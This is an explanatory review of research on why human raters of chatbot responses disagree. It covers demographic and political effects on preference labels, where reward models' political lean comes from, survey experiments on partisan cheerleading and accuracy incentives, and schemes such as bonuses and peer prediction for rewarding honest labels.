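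Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", then fitted a cumulative link mixed model. This model estimates how much each characteristic shifts the odds of a higher rating, while allowing for each person's general tendency to rate high or low. They report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, where 18% is a change in odds, not in rating points. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into more familiar terms.

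| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agreed, share of the first group that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Toxicity | 0.94 (not significant) | 48% |
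| Conservatives and liberals | Stereotypical bias | 1.04 (not significant) | 51% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Helpfulness | 1.00 (not significant) | 50% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

Politics therefore mattered on two of the five qualities, by about six percentage points. Even these two results are somewhat uncertain, because seven of the models' 70 coefficients fell below p = 0.05 and three or four would be expected to do so by chance. The p-values for politics were 0.006 and 0.01, weaker evidence than for ethnicity. A general tendency among conservatives to click "agree" would not explain the results, because they would then also have called more responses toxic.

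These gaps also do not show how many preference labels would change, because politics changes a label only if it affects one response more than the other. If conservatives rate every response as more sensitive than liberals do by the same small amount, the choice between two responses stays the same.

People who shared a political label still disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. This is a weak test of politics because the two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly. Men's and women's ratings did differ, but alpha within each gender was still only 0.38.

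### Models trained on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred. The gap between models trained on White raters' and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

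The choice of raters made a measurable difference, but a smaller one than some technical choices did. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the gap between the men's and women's models.

It is less clear that the models learned each group's values. GPT-4o-mini's scores reflected its own standard of emotional awareness, so a model that had learned what conservatives regard as emotionally aware could still have scored badly. The seven models also learned from the same samples of raters, which included only 208 conservatives. Any quirk of those conservatives would appear in all seven models and look like a consistent political effect. Comparing models trained on two random halves of the same group would show how large such quirks are.

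### How a clear difference can explain little of the variation

A group difference can be statistically significant and still account for almost none of the disagreement between raters. Suppose two equally large groups rate a set of responses, a share p₁ of the first group's labels are "toxic", and the share in the second is p₂. With p̄ as the average of the two, group membership explains this fraction of the variance in the labels:

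$$R^2 = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

For shares of 50% and 45%, the difference between the groups accounts for 0.25% of the variance. With 2,700 independent ratings from each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. With 100 ratings from each, it would be indistinguishable from chance. The share of variance is the same in both cases, because collecting more ratings makes the estimate more certain but doesn't change how much the groups differ.

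A small share of variance can still matter. If 60% of one group and 40% of another call a response toxic, group membership explains only 4% of the variance, yet the two groups would reach opposite verdicts by majority vote. That difference would matter to a developer who uses a population's view as the reference standard. But group membership would do little to explain why two random raters disagree, since two people from the same group would disagree 48% of the time and two people from different groups 52% of the time.

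Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity scores than other raters did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. In a dataset with enough posts of both kinds, conservatives and liberals could have the same average score while disagreeing about most of the individual posts. A regression that estimates one overall effect of politics would miss this disagreement.

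### What recent studies attribute to items and to raters

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed nearly 7,000 tweets in English and Spanish. Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not. In their mixed model, the variance was 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages. When the fixed logistic variance of 3.29 is included, tweets account for about 79% of the total variance and raters for about 13%.

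Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics account for 8% of the variance, but their figures do not support that number. The 8% is the logistic model's fixed variance. Demographics enter the model separately, so none of these shares measures them. The 13% comes from steady differences between raters that remain after the model accounts for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Those differences could reflect strictness, habitual carelessness, or values that demographics do not capture.

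Politics played a larger role in posts about the 2024 US election. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 posts in five categories. They measured the association between ideology and each label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no label, squaring V gives the share of variance that the groups explain:

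| Label | V for ideology | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0.27 | 7% |
| Hate speech | 0.17 | 3% |
| Conspiracy | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The strongest of these associations was for the speculation label, which centrists used most. The trend from liberal to conservative was very weak, with a correlation of −0.07. But workers further to the right labeled more posts as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14.

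The sample is also too small to separate ideology from personal habit. Only six of the workers were conservative, and the significance tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent even though they came from 34 people. If personal habits in using a label explained 20% of its variance, dividing the workers into five groups at random would typically produce a V of about 0.15, close to the figure for hate speech.

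Maurer and colleagues guarded against this problem by giving every rater and every item a separate adjustment. They examined four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, and tested up to 19 rater characteristics alongside hundreds of features of the text. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, though the wording of the posts did. An earlier analysis had reported demographic effects in one of those two, a dataset of offensive Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues suggest that those effects may have disappeared because their model allows for individual differences between raters. But their method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so small differences between groups may still exist.

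Some effects appeared only when raters' traits were analyzed together. In the hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Analyzing age alone would average these opposite differences and show little effect.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view less directly in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared language models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with individual people's labels. How much people disagreed about a text was a far better predictor of whether a model would match a given person's label than that person's gender, race or education. They also cite Hu and Collier's estimate that personal characteristics explain less than 10% of the variance in such labels.

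### Demographics and attitudes

These small shares do not rule out values as a cause, because demographics are a poor measure of values. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may hold opposite views about free speech, and people who call themselves conservative disagree on many issues. Correlations are also weaker when a trait affects ratings only indirectly. Suppose an attitude towards offensive language has a correlation of 0.5 with political affiliation and 0.4 with toxicity ratings. If politics affects the ratings only through that attitude, the correlation between politics and the ratings will be 0.2. Politics would then explain 4% of the variance in ratings, and the attitude would explain 16%.

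Studies that ask raters directly about their attitudes tend to find larger effects on labels than studies that look only at demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict individual people's ratings, found that demographics had less influence than earlier work had suggested. It cites 2024 research in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

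Maurer and colleagues found the same pattern in their two other datasets. One contains toxicity ratings from several countries and a questionnaire on moral foundations, which are broad moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and care. Care is how much a person values protecting vulnerable people from harm. When they split the 4,309 raters at random into two halves, care was the only rater characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both. This is among the better evidence that values affect labels, because the questionnaire asked about general moral views and not about the posts.

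The clearest predictors in the remaining dataset were whether a rater was fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predicted toxicity ratings in all three samples Maurer and colleagues analysed. But asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking for the toxicity rating again. A careless rater who clicked the same side of every scale would also make the two answers correlate, so this result is weaker evidence about values than the result for care.

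About half of the effects in the toxicity ratings from several countries appeared in one half of the raters but not the other, although both halves had similar demographics and rated the same comments. A developer who replaced one group of raters with another with similar demographics could therefore get somewhat different labels.

### Differences between countries

Values vary more across the world than within a typical pool of American crowd workers, so their effect on labels should be easier to detect in international data. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between Germans and Americans on any of the study's five qualities. But both countries are wealthy and Western, and the researchers note that their cultures are similar by global standards.

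Wider comparisons do show differences. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from many countries. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the PRISM study found that cultural background and personal values led to substantial variation in how people rated responses, including for helpfulness. In Mohammadi and colleagues' own data on sexism, raters living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of European raters of calling a tweet sexist, and Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters. These effects partly cancel out for a Black rater living in Africa, whose odds are about 0.3 times those of a White European.

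Some of that gap may not reflect values. Only about a quarter of the people who labelled English tweets lived in an English-speaking country, and some may have missed slang or an insult that a local reader would recognise. Those errors would not reflect a cultural view of sexism, and giving the raters more time would not do much to prevent them.

Preference data may also understate cultural differences because the responses offered to raters are too similar. Meta's Community Alignment project surveyed 15,000 people in five countries in 2025 and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models. According to Ali and colleagues, the project found that the models varied much less than the people did. A rater who prefers answers that put family duty before personal freedom cannot express that preference if both responses put freedom first. The rater will choose for another reason,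 such as length or clarity, and the label will contain no information about that value.

### Where a reward model's political lean comes from

Raters often lean left. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by 587 to 208 in Ali and colleagues' sample, and by 16 to six among the workers who labelled election posts. A reward model trained on the choices of left-leaning raters could plausibly learn their political preferences.

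Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was largest on climate change and animal rights, while on taxation the right-leaning statements scored slightly higher. On the minimum wage, the left-leaning statements scored about 0.6 points higher, so these models might well have favoured the response that argues for an increase.

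Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models without any human preferences, using four datasets of true and false statements about science, everyday facts and similar subjects. They removed the few political examples they found. The models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. A reward model can therefore acquire a political lean without any rater expressing a political preference.

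The source of that lean remains uncertain. Fulay and colleagues tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a writing style, and found that this could explain the result for only one dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. The lean, measured in reward, was also much smaller than in the models trained on human preferences, so raters could have added to it in those models. But reward scales differ between models, so the sizes are hard to compare.

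The base model, the model before any preference training, is another likely source of a model's political leanings. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that pretrained models already differed widely on both economic and social questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in models' training data and the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues. However, that data includes post-training material, so the correlation does not show which stage matters more. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models moved left after fine-tuning, which suggests that later training contributes something.

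The clearest test is to keep the preference labels the same and change the base model, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. Since both learned from the same labels, the raters cannot have caused the difference.

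Preference labels narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, which largely converged with about 100,000 pairs or more but still differed clearly with smaller datasets. A third family, Qwen, remained different from both even after 100,000 pairs. So labels do change a reward model's values, but the base model's values can persist, especially when there are few labels, and many public preference datasets have far fewer than 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues measured broad moral themes rather than left-right politics, which labels may affect differently.

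*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used PRISM and a set of survey questions to compare reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups. How closely a model matched a group's opinions depended mainly on the model, not on the group. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. Shared training text, similar raters or both could explain this.

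None of these experiments changes only the raters' politics and then measures the model's politics. Ali and colleagues come closest. They trained the same base models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, but tested emotional awareness instead of political stance. A developer who finds a political lean in a reward model therefore can't assume that its raters caused it, or that hiring a politically balanced group would remove it.

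### Which items bring out values

Raters' values affect their labels most clearly when a text concerns a group's identity or a current political dispute. Maurer and colleagues cite earlier work in which Black and White raters differed over posts with racial slurs or about police brutality. In their own analysis of the toxicity ratings from several countries, women may have rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. A general measure of "toxicity" dilutes such differences because it also covers many insults that nearly everyone judges the same way.

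Differences between groups are much harder to find in ordinary requests. In Ali and colleagues' study, conservatives and liberals gave almost identical helpfulness ratings, even though the prompts were about gender. People aged 51 to 60 rated responses as less helpful than those under 31 did, but people over 60 did not differ significantly, so a general difference in values between generations probably doesn't explain the result. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was better in everyday situations, with 10 people judging each situation. All the demographic groups it recorded favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Because these rates are averages, they could hide disagreements over particular situations.

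The mix of prompts therefore limits how much disagreement politics can cause. Suppose raters belong to two equally large political camps that choose opposite responses on every political item and agree on everything else. Two random raters come from different camps half the time, so on average they disagree on half of the political items. To produce the 23% to 37% disagreement in Casper and colleagues' survey, political items would have to make up 46% to 74% of the dataset. Some collections of safety prompts might approach that share, but a dataset of requests for recipes, code and homework help would not.

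## Experiments that pay for accuracy or prompt reflection

When labels divide along party lines, some raters may not believe the answers they choose. Political scientists have tested for this in surveys by paying some people for correct answers to factual questions and comparing them with people who earn nothing extra. If a small payment removes a gap between Democrats and Republicans, the gap probably did not reflect settled beliefs, since few people would give up a real conviction for fifty cents. Likewise, a partisan answer that disappears when people think for longer was not a firm commitment.

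A partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers may be sincere, but it may also come from people who don't know the right answer and so lose nothing by favouring their party. A changed answer doesn't always reveal a hidden belief either, because people may just guess what the researchers consider correct.

### Partisan cheerleading

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did (recounted in *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013). Some of those Democrats may have believed that unemployment had risen. Others may have suspected it had not, but used the question to criticise Reagan, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. These respondents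 read the question and slant their answers on purpose, so the cause is neither inattention nor sincere belief.

In the minimum wage example, a rater might think response A is the better answer but click B to support a higher minimum wage. If the pair came up again, the rater would probably click B again, so the formulas for repeated labels would count both clicks as careful and sincere.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, worked out when payment should stop cheerleading. Suppose a Democrat has to choose between an answer that flatters the Democrats and one that flatters the Republicans. Let p be the probability, in the Democrat's own mind, that the pro-Democratic answer is true. Let c be the pleasure of supporting the party and I the payment for a correct answer, both measured against the satisfaction of answering truthfully. The Democrat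 gives the pro-Democratic answer when

$$c > (1+I)(1-2p)$$

Without a payment, someone who puts p at 30% will cheerlead if c is above 0.4. If I is 1, c has to be above 0.8, so a payment of that size would change the answer of a person whose c is 0.6. But when p is 50%, the threshold for c is zero whatever the payment. People who don't know the answer will go on supporting their party, because the other answer is no more likely to earn them money.

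In 2008, Bullock and colleagues gave 419 Democrats and Republicans 20 seconds to answer each of 12 factual questions, on subjects such as casualties in Iraq. For some of them, every correct answer earned an entry, worth perhaps 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. On the eight questions that clearly divided the parties, payment cut the gap between their answers by 55%. In 2012 they ran another experiment, with 795 partisans on MTurk, and paid between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer. The gap fell by 60%, from 14.5% of the length of the answer scale to 5.8%.

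Another group in 2012 could also answer "don't know" and receive between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer. They did so 48% of the time, and the gap shrank to 2.8% of the scale, about 80% smaller than in the unpaid group. Bullock and colleagues conclude that at least half of the disagreement left after paying for correct answers came from people who knew that they didn't know the answer. But they scored every "don't know" as a neutral answer, and replacing a random 48% of answers with neutral ones would by itself shrink a gap of 5.8% to about 3.0%. The option therefore seems to have reduced the gap by replacing answers with neutral ones rather than by bringing the remaining answers closer together.

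The "don't know" option may also have attracted people who did not want to think. Participants answered with a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a random guess would be right roughly a fifth of the time. Even the lowest payment for "don't know" was therefore worth about as much as a guess, with no risk and less effort. A "tie" button that pays the same as any other label similarly lets hurried raters avoid the effort of choosing.

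Prior and colleagues obtained similar results with nationally representative samples. They asked about economic conditions in 2004 and 2008, and offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Payment reduced partisan differences by about half. In 2008, another group instead received a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The message reduced partisan differences about as much as payment did. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as opinion questions unless something motivates them to do otherwise.

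The effect of the incentives also depended on whether the questions mentioned President George W. Bush. The incentives cut the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who overstated economic problems from 16 percentage points to 5 when the questions did not mention him, but only from 22 points to 16 when they did.

### Partisanship as a shortcut

Congenial inference is another possible explanation for these results, besides cheerleading. Prior and colleagues point out that people who want to stay consistent with their politics may stop searching their memory once they find something that suits their party. For example, someone asked about unemployment under a president they dislike might remember a factory closure and stop there. Payment could make people search for longer, but on this account their unpaid answers were never knowingly wrong.

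Congenial inference combines the two main explanations for errors in preference labels, inattention and rater values. As in satisficing, the rater settles for an answer that seems good enough, but the rater's values determine which answer that is. Hurried raters who prefer the politically familiar response would produce labels that correlate with ideology, but with more time they might still correct many of those labels. A correlation between politics and labels therefore doesn't show that attentive raters would disagree as much.

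Researchers have not settled how much of the gap each process explains. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by Bullock and Lenz, concludes that partisan differences in survey answers often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their causes are hard to determine. In *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), Malka and Adelman are more sceptical of cheerleading and call the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous". They argue that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for their political loyalties, so those who drop a claim when it becomes costly may keep the loyalty that guides their behaviour.

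If that is right, a rater could abandon a partisan answer on a paid factual item and still choose the partisan response on the next, unpaid item.

### New claims and higher stakes

The early experiments found unusually large effects. Matthew Graham later re-examined two decades of this research, and his main finding was that partisan cheerleading accounts for about a quarter of survey bias (summarized in *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). More recent experiments have varied the material and the stakes.

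Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, showed people 16 political headlines, half of them true. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used 20 claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before, taken from politically charged findings in academic journals, with half of the findings reversed. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, asked for inflation forecasts before and after the 2024 presidential election.

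| Experiment | What people judged | Reward for accuracy | Fall in the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Political facts | Entries in a $200 draw | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Political facts | $0.10 to $1 per answer | 60% |
| Prior and colleagues | Economic facts | $1 or $2 per answer | About half |
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 1 | True and false headlines | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
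| Stein and colleagues, study 1 | Unfamiliar research findings | $0.10 gained or lost per answer | 33.5% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 2 | Unfamiliar research findings | $1.50 gained or lost per answer | 21.6% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Future inflation | Up to $10, a year later | About 70% |

The studies measured partisan gaps in different ways, so only large differences between the percentages are meaningful. The size of the reward doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Stein and colleagues raised the stakes fifteenfold between their first two studies, but payment reduced the gap no more in the second than in the first. Study 2 also used a different recruitment platform, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount, but partisan errors still cost its participants an average of $7.20 each.

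Familiarity is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has heard the unemployment figures can report them when paid for accuracy. With a new claim, people have only their related beliefs to go on, so they have no better answer to give when paid. Stein and colleagues also tested whether people were using ideology only to break ties. In a third study, participants could avoid any loss by rating a statement false, but the partisan gap remained, which suggests that many were fairly confident.

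Preference labelling is more like this situation than like a quiz about unemployment, because raters usually compare two responses they have never seen. If the results carry over, paying raters for accuracy would remove perhaps a quarter to a third of the partisan gap on checkable political claims. This estimate is rough at best, because Stein and colleagues chose claims that would divide liberals and conservatives.

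The experiments with news headlines suggest that payment does more than stop people from giving answers they don't believe. In the combined data from all four of Rathje and colleagues' experiments, payment had almost no effect on belief in false headlines that suited a person's side. It should have reduced those endorsements if people had known the headlines were false. Payment mainly led people to accept more true headlines that favoured the other party, 52% compared with 38% without payment in the first experiment. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, which fits extra effort better than a switch to honest answers. However, participants knew that fact-checkers had determined the correct answers, and some may have trusted mainstream sources more when money depended on their answers. The evidence on false claims that suit a person's side is also mixed, because Stein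 and colleagues found that payment reduced belief in them, from 52% to 42% in their first study.

Unpaid appeals for accuracy are less reliable than the success of Prior and colleagues' message suggests. Rathje and colleagues combined a short text about the value of accuracy with a promise of feedback. The combination made people more willing to believe true headlines from the other side but did not significantly reduce partisan bias overall. *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans’ belief* reports an experiment with 2,009 conservative Republicans that tested a message presenting accuracy as a conservative value. People who read the message said they valued accuracy more, but they did not judge headlines significantly better.

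Researchers also disagree about whether partisans answer economic questions sincerely. In Rholes and Wabitsch's study, conducted in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats who were not paid for accuracy expected inflation of 11.6% on average, while Republicans who were not paid for accuracy expected prices to fall by 2.1%. Among participants whose pay depended on accuracy, the two parties' average forecasts did not differ significantly. However, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of the same political period in which partisan views of the economy may have been sincere. Forecasting a number that official statistics will later confirm or refute is quite different from saying how the economy is doing.

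Peterson and Iyengar paid people for correct answers on politicised topics such as climate change and voter fraud. Descriptions of the result differ in emphasis. Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment reduced the partisan divide by a third, while PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) says payment reduced it "only slightly". Payment also had no effect on whether people chose a partisan news source when looking for information. People who were only pretending to believe their side's claims would have had good reason to consult other sources when money was at stake.

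### How vague answer options widen the gap

The form of a question can also create a partisan gap. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding*, collected 187 factual questions from 47 American surveys, with about 162,000 answers. The share of correct answers differed between Democrats and Republicans by an average of only about 6.5 percentage points. On roughly 30% of the questions, partisans knew less than their opponents about facts that suited their own side.

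Vague answer options predicted the size of the gap, but most other features of a question did not. If a survey asks whether unemployment got "better" or "somewhat worse", two people who know the same figure can choose different options to suit their parties. Roush and Sood left out questions about how "the economy" as a whole was doing because no single fact could settle them. The average gap on those questions was about 15 points.

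Preference labels are usually closer to the vague questions. A rater has to decide whether a response is "better" or "slightly better", and the form often doesn't define either term. A rater's politics can affect how they weigh tone against completeness, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Asking whether a response contains a false statement would leave less room for this influence, but it would not tell the developer which response people prefer.

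### Whether more thought reduces bias

Psychologists have also debated the roles of inattention and ideology. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand asked why people believe false political headlines. One possible explanation is that people don't think enough. The other is motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend conclusions that suit them. On a strong version of this view, careful thinkers should be the most partisan, since they are best at finding arguments for their own side.

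Across two studies, 3,446 MTurk workers judged the accuracy of real and fake headlines and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but a quick check shows that it costs 5.

People who scored higher on the test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. In the first study, with 802 participants, Clinton supporters with higher scores were less likely to believe fake headlines that suited Democrats (a correlation of −0.25). For Trump supporters and fake headlines that suited Republicans, the correlation was −0.08 and not statistically significant, whereas motivated reasoning predicts a positive correlation.

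Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because a careless participant would do badly on both the reflection test and the headlines. Pennycook and Rand counted tempting wrong answers instead of correct ones and found similar results, so random clicking probably doesn't explain the pattern. "Lazy, not biased" is still a strong claim given that the overall correlation between test scores and the ability to tell real headlines from fake ones was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variance between people.

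*Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) extended the work to misleading partisan headlines about real events. Clever partisans may find a slanted story easier to defend than a blatant fabrication. Among 1,973 Americans, more reflective people were no more likely to accept slanted headlines from their own side, and in most cases they were better at telling them from true ones. The study shares two authors with the original, so it is not an independent replication.

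These results all compare different people, who may also differ in knowledge or education. In a 2020 experiment, Bago, Rand and Pennycook instead limited how much people could deliberate. As Ross and colleagues summarise it, time pressure and a distracting mental task made people believe more fake headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. This is better evidence that haste causes errors, and it suggests that hurried judgements are not simply more partisan than careful ones.

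The main evidence for the opposing view comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues, who called their theory motivated numeracy. They asked people to interpret a table of results from an invented study, on either a skin cream or gun control. In a similar example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, which suggests that gun control reduces crime. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 would conclude the opposite.

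In Kahan and colleagues' study, people who were good with numbers usually did better, but not when the correct answer contradicted their politics. The participants who were best with numbers were therefore the most divided. If raters behaved this way, hiring raters with more skill or asking them to think more could increase political disagreement in the labels.

Most later studies have not found this effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. They then tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other divisive topics. Numerical skill improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited the participant's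 politics. On gun control, the original study's topic, the difference ran in the opposite direction but was not significant. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found no significant sign that numeracy increased partisan bias, but describes the result as inconclusive.

In a study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their political identity, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers accounted for their earlier beliefs about the policy. More numerate people made fewer errors on both sides, but the political gap was the same for them as for everyone else. If extra care affects labels in a similar way, it would make raters more accurate about checkable claims and leave much of their partisan disagreement in place. But numeracy is different from effort, which the study did not vary.

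### Bonuses for labelling work

Projects usually pay raters per item. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that collected about 20,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, paid crowd workers $0.25 per pair, assuming each would take about a minute. That comes to $15 an hour, but a worker who spends 20 seconds on each pair earns $45 an hour. Some projects reduce this incentive to rush. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes one that also paid by the task but added a bonus when workers' estimated earnings fell below $15 an hour. The bonus reduced the earnings workers lost by going slowly, but it didn't reward accuracy.

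Paying raters more per item does not necessarily make their labels more accurate. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that crowd workers who earned more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. Bonuses for good work are more promising, though Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that they improve quality only on tasks where extra effort makes a difference. A rater who tries harder can discover that a response cites a book that doesn't exist, but effort is less likely to settle which of two jokes is funnier.

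Even where effort helps, the gains can be small. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports a randomised experiment in which people labelled images for a base payment of £4.50. Some could earn another £3 for accuracy, and this bonus increased accuracy by 3%. People who had both the bonus and clear rules did best, with 86.7% correct. They took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had vaguer instructions and no bonus. Payment and clear rules together seem to have made people somewhat more careful, but the task had definite right answers.

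No published experiment appears to have offered a bonus to only some raters of chatbot responses, chosen at random. The closest is the golden-question study by Liu, Cai and colleagues, in which every rater could earn the same bonus.

The missing experiment would be informative if it measured more than accuracy on test items. Suppose the developer offered half the raters a bonus for answering golden questions correctly, then compared both groups on ordinary pairs, some of which appeared twice. If inattention causes most of the disagreement, the bonus should make raters more consistent with themselves and with each other. If raters already read carefully and hold different values, the bonus should change little. It could also make raters more consistent with themselves while the gap between political groups stays the same or widens, because raters who had been guessing now read carefully and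 sincerely disagree. Raters might also save their effort for the golden questions, in which case a null result on ordinary pairs would be weak evidence about values.

### Paying for agreement

Researchers cannot simply repeat the partisan-pay experiments with preference labels, because those experiments need questions with known correct answers. Official statistics show whether unemployment fell, so researchers can pay people who answer correctly. No comparable source shows whether a neutral answer about the minimum wage is better than one that takes a side. Developers who want to reward good labels on such questions can often check them only against other people's labels.

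Paying for agreement can change what people report without making them more careful. Suppose 75% of attentive raters prefer response A, and everyone earns a bonus for matching another rater chosen at random. A rater who prefers B has a 25% chance of earning the bonus by labeling honestly and a 75% chance by choosing A. If all the raters who prefer B switch, agreement between raters rises from 62.5% to 100%, and agreement within raters is also 100%. The formulas for repeated labels would then imply that the raters were careful and unanimous, even though a quarter of them had hidden their preference for B.

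Rathje and colleagues' second experiment shows that a financial reward can also interfere with accuracy. They paid some people to identify headlines that members of their own party would like, before asking whether the headlines were true. Each person's accuracy score was the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones they accepted. People paid only for accuracy averaged 3.01, while those paid for both tasks averaged 2.42. People paid only for predicting what their party would like averaged 1.78, not significantly below the 2.02 average of people who received no bonus. Thinking about what their party would like seems to have reduced the benefit of paying people for accuracy.

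Sometimes, however, a developer wants raters to conform. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT contractors for agreement with the researchers as an example of the extension model, in which raters apply the designers' judgement for them. Under this model, the researchers' labels serve as the correct answers, and a bonus for matching them rewards raters for doing their job.

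### Peer prediction and its limits

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. These methods, known as peer prediction, pay each person according to how their answer compares with other people's, but adjust the payment so that a minority view can still be rewarded. One of the best known is the Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

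A related method, the peer truth serum, is easier to follow. A rater earns something only by matching another rater, but a match on a rarer answer pays more. Suppose everyone expects 75% of labels to favour A. A match on A pays 1/0.75, or 1.33 points, and a match on B pays 1/0.25, or 4 points. Now suppose that a rater who likes B takes this as a sign that B is more popular than expected, and raises the estimate of its share from 25% to 35%. For the estimates to balance, a rater who likes A should put the share of A at about 78%. Their expected payments are then:

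| Rater's sincere preference | Expected points for clicking A | Expected points for clicking B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.87 | 1.40 |

Both raters do best by telling the truth, even though B is the less popular response.

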